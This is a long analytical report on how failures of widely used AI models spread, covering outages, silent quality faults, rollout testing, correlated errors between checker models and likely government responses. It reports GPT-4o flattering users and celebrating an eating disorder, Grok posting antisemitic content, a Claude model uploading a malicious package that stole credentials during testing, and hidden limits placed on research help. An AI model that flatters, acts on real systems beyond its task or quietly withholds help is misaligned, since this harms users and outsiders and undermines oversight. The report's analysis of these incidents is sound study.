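Clemens Fuest, the president of Germany's ifo Institute, used the order to argue for more European data centres, chip factories and energy supply. According to DW, he said the United States controls 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%. CrowdStrike, by comparison, sold less than a fifth of the world's endpoint security. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American share covers many companies, but a decision by the American government could affect all of them at once.

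Hospitals, banks and public services can also depend on a model through another supplier. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and build products with it for clients in finance, health care and government. DXC, another technology company, plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. A bank with no Anthropic contract could then lose a service because of a failure at Anthropic.

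These announcements describe plans, and neither they nor Fuest's percentages show how many hospitals or banks would have to stop work if one model failed. Microsoft could estimate the number of crashed Windows machines within a day of the CrowdStrike outage, but the AI companies' logs for 3 September list the models and times, not which organisations lost a service or what they used it for. Regulators would need that information, and how long each organisation could manage without the model, to decide which AI providers are critical third parties.

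### What it takes to switch providers

A customer that wants a backup needs an account with a second provider, permission to send its data there and enough capacity reserved for an emergency. It also has to test its instructions on the second model, because two models can respond differently to the same request. Many companies then use a gateway, a program that passes requests from their software to several providers and can redirect them when one fails.

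The gateway can fail too. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which 100 automated programs were using a gateway when the provider had a brief error. All 100 retried at the same fixed intervals, so each wave of requests used up the provider's limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Waiting a random time before each retry would have spread the requests out.

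In another test, two processes handled the same conversation at once and one overwrote the other's record. Part of the conversation disappeared, although the system reported every request as successful. Pandey and Singh also describe a gateway that did not reset its count of active requests after a provider failed, so it could keep refusing a customer's requests after the provider recovered. They list only five faults and do not estimate how common the faults are. But several appear only when a provider is having problems, so a customer should rehearse the switch before having to make it.

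Even a gateway that works perfectly can redirect requests only if other providers have spare capacity. Suppose *n* providers of equal size each use the same share of their capacity, and *k* of them fail. The others can take over all the work only if that share was no more than (*n* − *k*) / *n*.

| Equal providers | Highest safe use if one fails | Highest safe use if two fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No provider left |
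| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

One hospital could switch successfully to another provider's model, but thousands of customers could not all do so at once if the other providers lacked spare capacity. For example, if three providers each use 80% of their capacity and one fails, the other two have room for only half of its work. Real providers differ in size, and some requests can wait, but spare capacity seems to be scarce. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 partly to relax its usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and it rationed Fable 5 when the model returned in July. On 4 March a temporary loss of capacity caused errors in several of OpenAI's models (OpenAI (2026)).

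A second provider helps most if the two fail independently. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over 90 days, ChatGPT was unavailable for about eight hours and Claude's website for about 13. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to be down together for only about three minutes in that period. On 3 September, both had problems for about an hour and a half. One such day does not prove a common cause, especially as failures may cluster at busy times and many requests still worked. But it shows that a customer with two providers cannot count on so little overlap. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) makes the same point about companies that treat a second model as their backup.

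The kind of backup a customer needs depends on the failure. Customers can reach some Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic, which could help if Anthropic's website failed. It did not help in June, when Fable 5 disappeared from all of them. Moving to OpenAI would have given customers another model, but from a company subject to the same government. Two models from different companies can also depend on the same data centre or network.

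An AI provider may depend on a competitor for computing capacity. When SpaceXAI leased its data centre to Anthropic, Musk reserved the right to take back the capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a new supply risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Anthropic uses several other suppliers, which should reduce the impact of losing any one of them.

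Customers can rarely see these connections. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies cannot judge the risk of a joint failure unless providers explain what they depend on. A company that keeps Grok as a backup for Claude, for example, would need to know whether an outage in Memphis could stop both.

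## When a widely used AI model keeps running but gives wrong results

At 00:50 UTC on 22 September 2026, several Claude models began returning errors. According to Anthropic's incident log, the company posted a public notice seven minutes later. A year earlier, Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix for a fault that left Claude running but made some of its answers worse.

Providers can detect an outage automatically because requests fail or take too long. A wrong answer arrives on time, so the monitoring software counts it as a success. Someone has to check the answer to find the mistake, which is often hard for users because they asked about something they did not know.

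Models also give different answers to the same question, so one bad answer is weak evidence that anything has changed. If a fault affects only a small share of requests, some users complain while others have no trouble. Meanwhile, people act on the model's answers.

Users may also suspect the provider of making its model worse on purpose. In November 2026, people complained online that Claude was sabotaging their projects. The complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). Anthropic denied having trained Claude to do this. But it admitted that Fable 5 had hidden limits on its help with research in June, as MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reported. A user who gets a poor answer cannot tell from the answer alone whether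 the cause is an ordinary mistake, a fault or a hidden limit.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude did by default in Claude Code, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change inside the program, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

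On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make resuming a session after a break of more than an hour cheaper and faster. The program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so again at every later step, leaving Claude with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that Claude forgot things and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

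On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem with it. The company ran a broader set of tests during its investigation, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

The memory bug is the most instructive of the three because it passed so many checks, including human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff were using different versions of the program from the one customers had.

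According to InfoQ, one user, Stella Laurenzo, found evidence of the decline in 6,852 of her own Claude Code session files, which showed that Claude had shifted from studying the code before changing it to editing it straight away. Anthropic's report does not confirm everything she claimed, but her audit shows that a customer who keeps detailed records can detect a change that the provider's tests have missed.

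### Claude's intermittent errors in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers earlier faults that affected the servers that run Claude. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in traffic distribution made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers.

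About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others were unaffected. Anthropic deployed a fix between 4 and 18 September.

A separate configuration error, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anyone could recognise the mistake, but Anthropic did not roll it back until 2 September, eight days later, because it appeared in few answers.

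The remaining fault was harder to find. Claude writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is, and a bug in software for Google's chips sometimes made it drop the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until August 2025, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause. The same question could then get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. As with Falcon's missing 21st value, the bug had existed for months before another change exposed it.

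Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group first, and also uses benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks. These missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). The company's privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. According to Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped isolate the faults.

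Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the servers that customers use. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. General tests of answer quality could easily miss a rare error that a precise test of the word-selection code would catch.

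### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement and ChatGPT celebrated the hunger.

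OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked useful separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

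The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, although not all of them would have used the new version in those few days.

### Grok's posts on X

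xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, changed some of the code behind Grok's account on X at about 11 p.m. Pacific Time on 7 July 2025. The company later said that the change had accidentally restored old instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the change was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. Grok had posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

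Another change may have contributed. Czopek (2025) pointed out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk said that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked. These explanations are compatible, but they make it harder to tell which change would have been enough to cause the posts.

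xAI found this failure much faster than Anthropic found its own, probably because the posts were public and plainly offensive. A post from Grok's account credited X's users with helping xAI identify the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). When a model makes a subtle mistake in a private conversation, the public can't see it or report it.

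### Tests that missed the important condition

CrowdStrike's tests had failed to include a specific condition in field 21. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar gaps.

| Change | Checks it passed | What the checks lacked | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's July 2024 rule | Validator | A run of the rule in the interpreter | 78 minutes |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Automated tests and A/B test | A test for flattery | About 5 days |
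| Claude Code memory bug, 2026 | Code reviews, automated tests, staff use | The conditions in which customers met the bug | 15 days |
| Claude Code length limit, 2026 | Weeks of internal tests | A broad enough set of tests | 4 days |

OpenAI's A/B test was also weak because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the update had trained the model to give answers that users liked. Flattery could therefore improve the test result. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar flaw because it relied on the same incorrect definitions file as the analysts who wrote the rule.

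The clearest difference is that OpenAI had a warning about the new model before release and overruled it. CrowdStrike has not reported any such warning about the July file. OpenAI's decision was understandable, because its testers had only a vague impression and several other results were good. But those results provided little information about flattery, and only the testers had noticed that the model's manner had changed.

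OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is hard to measure. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). This shows that the company will sometimes delay a release, but not that it would do so over a few testers' unease.

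### How many answers a staged rollout needs

If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1,000 machines, all of them would have stopped responding, and engineers would have noticed within minutes without any statistical analysis.

Suppose instead that a model normally gets 1% of its answers wrong and an update raises this to 1.5%. The provider gives the old version to one group of users and the new version to another, then grades a sample of answers from each. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the versions are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The number of graded answers it needs in each group is approximately

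*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 0.01 and 0.015. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The formula gives about 7,700 answers in each group. It divides by the square of the difference between the error rates, so detecting a difference half as large requires roughly four times as many answers.

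| Rise in wrong answers | Graded answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 |

Grading the answers takes longer than collecting them. If 1,000 users each ask eight questions a day, the model gives 8,000 answers a day. At two minutes per answer, one person would need 513 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work, to grade the 15,400 answers in the two groups.

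An AI grader would be much faster, but its mistakes would make the difference between the versions harder to detect. Suppose it catches 80% of the wrong answers and marks 5% of the correct ones as wrong. The measured error rates would be 5.75% and 6.125%, and the provider would need about 62,000 answers in each group instead of 7,700.

The same formula helps explain why Anthropic's 2025 fault lasted so long. Assume that Sonnet 4 normally got 1% of its answers wrong, but 11% when a request went to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would have risen only from 1% to 1.08%, and detecting that rise takes about 250,000 graded answers in each group. If engineers had compared the servers receiving misrouted requests with the others, fewer than 100 answers from each would probably have been enough. Providers can therefore find some faults much sooner if they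 record which server and software version produced each answer.

Testing an update on a large sample of users cannot reveal a problem that nobody checks for. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update to a small group of users first, and the same kind of feedback from more users would only have made the company more confident that users liked it.

### Harm that remains after a rollback

A rollback changes only a model's later answers. Developers who used Claude Code while it had the memory bug may have put bad code into their own products, and Anthropic's fix did not alter that code. A bank that refused a loan because of a wrong answer would have to find the case and reconsider it. xAI could delete Grok's posts, but people had already read them and could have copied them.

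CrowdStrike's customers also had to repair damage after CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file, but they could see which computers had crashed. Wrong answers are much harder to find. Suppose a fault raised a model's error rate from 1% to 1.5%, and a company accepted 10,000 code changes from the model during the fault. About 150 of the changes would be wrong, 50 of them because of the fault. If checking one change takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 would take almost 1,700 hours.

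A customer that had logged the date and Claude Code version for each change could narrow its search by starting with those made between 26 March and 10 April. Such records would have helped less in 2025, when only some requests went to the wrong servers and customers could not see which.

The harm can grow much faster when nobody reviews the model's work. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running commands, installing software or sending email. If 1,000 companies each ran an agent that took 100 actions an hour, day and night, the agents would take 36 million actions in 15 days, the time Anthropic took to fix the memory bug. A fault that raised the error rate from 1% to 1.5% would cause 180,000 additional wrong actions over that period. Human reviewers who caught nine in ten would reduce that to 18,000.

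Mistakes can also accumulate within a task. If a task has 20 steps and one wrong step spoils it, an error rate of 1% per step means that about 18% of tasks fail. At 1.5%, about 26% fail. Agents do better when they notice and correct their mistakes. The larger difference in failure rates is easier for the provider to detect, which it could do by grading about 430 complete tasks from each version.

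An AI agent's action can spread quickly. During one of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, while treating the real site as part of a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package stole login details there and used them to reach other systems.

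This incident limits repair in the same way a faulty update does, although a faulty update did not cause it. Deleting the package from PyPI could stop new downloads, but neither that nor restoring an older version of the model could recover the stolen login details.

### Whether a second model would catch the mistake

Customers could ask a second model to check the first one's answers. This helps more if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

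The more accurate models in that study tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. The figures may have changed for the models of late 2026, but the greater similarity among better models' mistakes is a reason not to assume that the problem will disappear.

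People who write software independently also make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to students at two universities, who wrote 27 separate versions of the program. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than independent errors would predict.

Suppose two models each get 10% of multiple-choice questions wrong, and a customer investigates whenever the models' answers differ.

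| Assumption | Both wrong | Same answer when both are wrong | Mistakes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% of questions | One third | 0.33% of questions |
| Shared errors | 5% of questions | 60% | 3% of questions |

The 5% is an assumption, while the 60% comes from Kim and colleagues. When the models share errors, the second still catches 70% of the first one's mistakes, but nine times as many go unnoticed as would if the errors were independent.

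A checking model can still be valuable. When Anthropic later gave two of its own models the code change that had caused the memory bug, along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the mistake and Opus 4.6 did not. A checker therefore does not always need to come from a different company, although in this case it needed to be a newer model.

A second model is probably most useful for detecting a sudden fault at one provider. The server problems of August 2025 affected only Anthropic's models, so a customer who regularly compared their answers with those of another company's model could have seen disagreements increase without grading any answers. Comparison would work less well for detecting flattery, because several companies may train their models on what users like, and those models could all agree with the user.

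## What the outage predicts about government responses to an AI model failure

No AI failure has yet caused as much visible disruption in one day as the CrowdStrike outage. If one does, the events after 19 July 2024 suggest how governments will respond, provided that the failure is accidental and does not kill many people, and that the provider repairs it within about ten days.

### A forecast with dates

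| Response | After the CrowdStrike outage | Forecast for a similar AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Same day | Within a week |
| Company's technical report | Full analysis after 18 days | Within two months |
| Changes to how the company releases updates | In use after 13 days | Within three months |
| Hearing in a national legislature | After 67 days | Within six months |
| Lawsuits | Within weeks | Within six months |
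| National or joint guidance | After about three months | Within a year |
| Binding international rule | None by December 2026 | None within two years |

The predictions in the first six rows are fairly safe. Companies usually apologise after a public failure, and large losses tend to lead to lawsuits. The prediction in the last row is more open to dispute. It would be wrong if, within two years, states accepted a new obligation under international law and gave the failure as a reason. A new EU law would not count, because the EU can already legislate for its members without another treaty.

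States may also agree on AI rules for reasons unrelated to an accident. In September 2024, seven weeks after the outage, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments had negotiated it for years, and no product failure prompted it. Another treaty like that would matter a great deal but would not refute the forecast.

### The case for the same response

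Most of the likely reasons governments made no rule in 2024 would also apply to an AI model failure. An accident has no attacker to punish, the provider has a strong incentive to repair its product, and customers and insurers bear most of the losses. The provider could also repair a hosted model faster than customers recovered in 2024.

Governments are also divided over AI. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the UN General Assembly for "a single set of global principles and standards". Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that Trump brought AI executives together that month to sign an agreement that relied mainly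 on self-regulation. Many of the most widely used models are American, so a treaty without the United States would leave out the government best placed to enforce it.

Even deaths allegedly linked to chatbots have so far led only to domestic measures, not to a binding international rule. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. His father testified to a US Senate subcommittee three weeks later. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies that offer chatbots, and in October California enacted a law on companion chatbots. This was a stronger response than CrowdStrike faced.

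*Global outage should make us question the wisdom of AI*, an Irish Times column published in the week after the CrowdStrike outage, predicted that people would quickly forget the event. That prediction was right as far as international law is concerned. But the column also argued that a similar AI failure could be much more serious and much harder to fix, which is the first reason to doubt that governments would respond to one in the same way.

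### The case that AI is different

CrowdStrike could test its repair by running the faulty rule on a computer and checking whether the computer crashed. An AI company can test a fix in the same way when the bug is in the ordinary code around a model, such as the one that made Claude Code lose its memory. Proving that a model has stopped behaving badly is much harder. In November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, wrote to Burnham that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will always do what its developers want (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

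A repaired model could pass thousands of tests and still give many bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 30,000 tests without a bad answer, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.01%, or 100,000 bad answers a day for a model that gives a billion answers a day. Lowering the limit to 100 a day would take 30 million clean tests, and the tests would have to resemble users' real questions. A government that wanted proof of a repair might have to keep the model offline for months or accept some risk.

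AI agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. CrowdStrike's update crashed only its own customers' machines, but an agent could break into the computers of a company that has no connection with the AI provider. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, about an agent that hacked a Barbadian bank, and she agreed that the company behind the agent should be liable, according to allAfrica (2026).

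Mottley also wanted governments to buy a model only if they had a "kill switch", a right to cut it off in an emergency. European lawmakers had used the same phrase in June for Washington's power to cut them off. Mottley's switch would protect Barbados from a faulty model that its own banks and hospitals used, but it would not stop an agent run by a customer in another country from attacking them.

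Governments already treat AI as a matter of national security, which they never did with Falcon's update process. In June, within three days of the release of two Anthropic models, the United States ordered the company to withdraw them from foreigners, without holding a hearing. Just Security called this a remarkable contrast with the administration's earlier "hands off" policy on exporting AI models. It warned that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have to keep relying on private, one-off orders.

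Hidden harm, uncertain repairs and injured outsiders are good reasons to expect a stronger response than in 2024. Security concerns are also a reason to expect governments to act quickly, but they may not lead to a treaty. A government that can issue a secret order may see little need for one, and it may not want to tell rivals what went wrong with its best models.

### Four initiatives in ten weeks

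Between late September and the end of November 2026, governments and the United Nations announced four international initiatives on AI safety. In 2024, by contrast, no state appears to have proposed an agreement about the CrowdStrike outage.

| Initiative | Reasons officials gave | Cited outages? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | Common threats, transparency, national security | No | No published obligation |
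| Paris Call, 9 November | Misuse, more autonomous models, loss of control | No | No |
| UN secretary-general's call for a framework, 23 November | Outages, cyberattacks, unexpected behaviour by AI | Yes | No, a request to states |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, 30 November | AI that improves itself, AI-assisted attacks | No | No, a proposal |

The US-China channel is meant to let the two governments contact each other about a serious AI incident. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The governments agreed to the channel and to faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Agreeing to both together is consistent with the view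 that they see AI as a security matter.

But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the agreement would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

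The signatories of the Paris Call, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The companies among them also promise ways to shut down models under their control, and the governments recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale damage crosses borders. All the signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warnings, but they have not agreed on a joint system for doing so and only see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadlines or penalties.

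That text lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. Two weeks later, President Macron put the total at 18 leaders and 11 companies, according to allAfrica, so others may have joined. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked enforcement power. Macron has suggested making its principles a condition of access to markets. That could bind companies through national or EU law, but it would not create a duty between states.

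António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went furthest when he asked states in Bridgetown to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He began by citing the "recent technological outages and cyberattacks" that had exposed the weakness of digital systems (Guterres, 2026, *Global Call for Urgent Action*). The next day he repeated his call for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not ask for the wider framework to be binding, and he leaves office at the end of December.

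Burnham wants the G20 to agree on the Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His main reason is that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He also thinks attackers probably used AI tools in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

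Outages were a minor cause at most. The US-China agreement and the Paris Call both came before the Microsoft outage of 12 November and the failures that followed it. The chatbot outages of 3 September came earlier, but neither the published wording of the US-China agreement nor the Paris Call mentions them. Burnham spoke after the November outages and gave other reasons. Only Guterres cited outages, as one danger among several.

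In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems in security tests, and these incidents are a more plausible influence. The Paris Call refers to "AI control incidents", and Guterres mentioned systems that behave in ways their developers did not anticipate. But neither named a particular case, and the wording could also come from AI developers' warnings and fear of future models.

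Events in 2026 so far support part of each view. Those who think AI is different can point to much more diplomacy, even before any accident on the scale of CrowdStrike. But none of the four initiatives is binding on any state. It is too early to call this a failure of the Manchester Compact or the UN framework, since neither was due before 2027.

### Who would have to report a failure

The first binding duties after an AI failure would come from laws already in force. The broadest is in the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious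 and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for a first report. Companies that sign it have two days after learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition covers only stolen model weights or a loss of control, if either causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law defines a catastrophic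 risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| Failure | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| A model is unavailable for a day | Probably no report, unless it causes serious harm | No report |
| A model gives wrong medical or financial answers for weeks | Report if they cause serious harm | Probably no report |
| An agent breaks into foreign computers | Report if it causes serious harm | Report only if someone is hurt or another narrow condition applies |

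An outage like CrowdStrike's might not fall under the EU's infrastructure category, which requires "irreversible" disruption, because the computers worked again after repair. A European bank would probably have to report first. Under DORA, it must notify its regulator of a major incident within 24 hours of discovering it, whether or not the AI provider reports anything.

Neither the AI Act nor California's law requires a company to inform governments outside the law's own territory. If an American model harmed patients in Germany and Barbados, the provider might have to tell the AI Office about the German cases, but Barbados would depend on the company, the press or another government for information. The US-China channel would not help Barbados either. After Chernobyl, by contrast, states agreed by treaty to notify countries that a nuclear accident might affect.

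### A day without a major model

If a configuration error took one of the leading models offline everywhere for 24 hours, the provider would apologise that day, publish a technical report within weeks and promise to test such changes on a small group first. Legislators would ask why so many public services use the same model. Regulators would ask banks for their backup plans, and Britain's Treasury would come under more pressure to designate AI companies as critical third parties.

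Most customers would recover little money from the provider, because their contracts cap its liability. Insurance could matter more than in a short outage, because many policies start to pay only after eight to 12 hours. In a full-day outage, customers could claim for the remaining 12 to 16 hours. Insurers and customers would argue about whether the policy covers an accident at a supplier, as United and Homesite have done.

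A binding international rule would be very unlikely, with perhaps a 1% chance within two years. This estimate is a judgement. It is lower than the rates calculated from past failures because those rates come from a small sample and don't reflect the deadlock at the United Nations.

Governments would respond much more strongly to a model outage in either of two cases. If patients died because hospitals could not treat them without the model, the forecast would no longer apply. If a government order caused the outage, other states would have a government to complain to, as India and France did in June.

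### Weeks of wrong medical or financial answers

A fault that makes an AI medical assistant recommend slightly wrong doses might go unnoticed for weeks. A hospital or an outside researcher would probably find it first, by comparing patients' results before and after an update. The provider could restore the old version in a day, but hospitals would have to search their records for patients who had received bad advice. The number of known victims would rise as they searched, so the news would get worse after the repair, whereas in the CrowdStrike outage it got better.

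Medical and financial regulators would lead the response because they have powers that cybersecurity agencies lack, such as ordering a company to withdraw a medical product or a bank to reconsider its loans. Lawsuits would also be a greater risk to the model's provider than they were to CrowdStrike, because a patient who never accepted the provider's contract has not agreed to a cap on damages. The patient would still have to show that a fault in the model, rather than the illness or a doctor's mistake, caused the injury.

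Britain's Post Office scandal is a closer precedent for this scenario than the CrowdStrike outage. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu, kept running while it showed shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts relied on its faulty data to convict more than 900 people who ran local post offices. Britain held a public inquiry, set up compensation schemes and in 2024 passed a law quashing convictions. This response was far stronger than any to the CrowdStrike outage, but it took many years and was confined to Britain, although the supplier was foreign.

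Hidden harm makes a public inquiry and new national laws more likely, but the chance of a binding international rule within two years is perhaps 2%. That chance would rise if the same fault had harmed identifiable people in many countries, especially if the provider had known about the fault and kept quiet. Governments outside the provider's home country would then have a strong argument for a right to information, because with it they could have warned their own hospitals.

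### An agent that harms another country

Suppose an American company gives an AI agent a routine task, and the agent breaks into a payment system in Barbados to complete it. Banks there cannot process payments for three days. At first, officials might reasonably think the United States or a criminal group had attacked them. The AI provider's logs could show otherwise, but Barbados would have no clear right to see them.

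The bank could sue the provider without a contractual cap on damages, but it would have to prove negligence and probably go to an American court. Criminal law would be less useful, since the main cybercrime treaties cover deliberate acts and nobody intended the break-in. Barbados could ask the United States for compensation. If American officials had known the model might do this and let the company release it anyway, Barbados would have a stronger case than any country had after the CrowdStrike outage. Even then, it would have to persuade a court or the American government that international law required the United States to prevent the break-in.

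States have accepted responsibility for accidents abroad in spaceflight. In January 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Under a 1972 convention, states must pay for damage that their space launches, including private ones, cause on the ground in other countries, even if nobody was careless. However, states agreed to that rule before the accident, when very few of them could launch anything, whereas millions of people can already start an AI agent.

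The most likely response is a diplomatic protest, a payment by the company, emergency restrictions on the model and a joint statement by affected governments. But the forecast is also most likely to be wrong in this scenario, with perhaps a 10% chance of a binding rule within two years. The victims would be outside the country that regulates the provider, and governments could not treat the failure as a dispute between a vendor and its customers. Governments could also draw on existing wording, since the Paris Call already mentions harm that crosses borders and Guterres has asked for openness about incidents.

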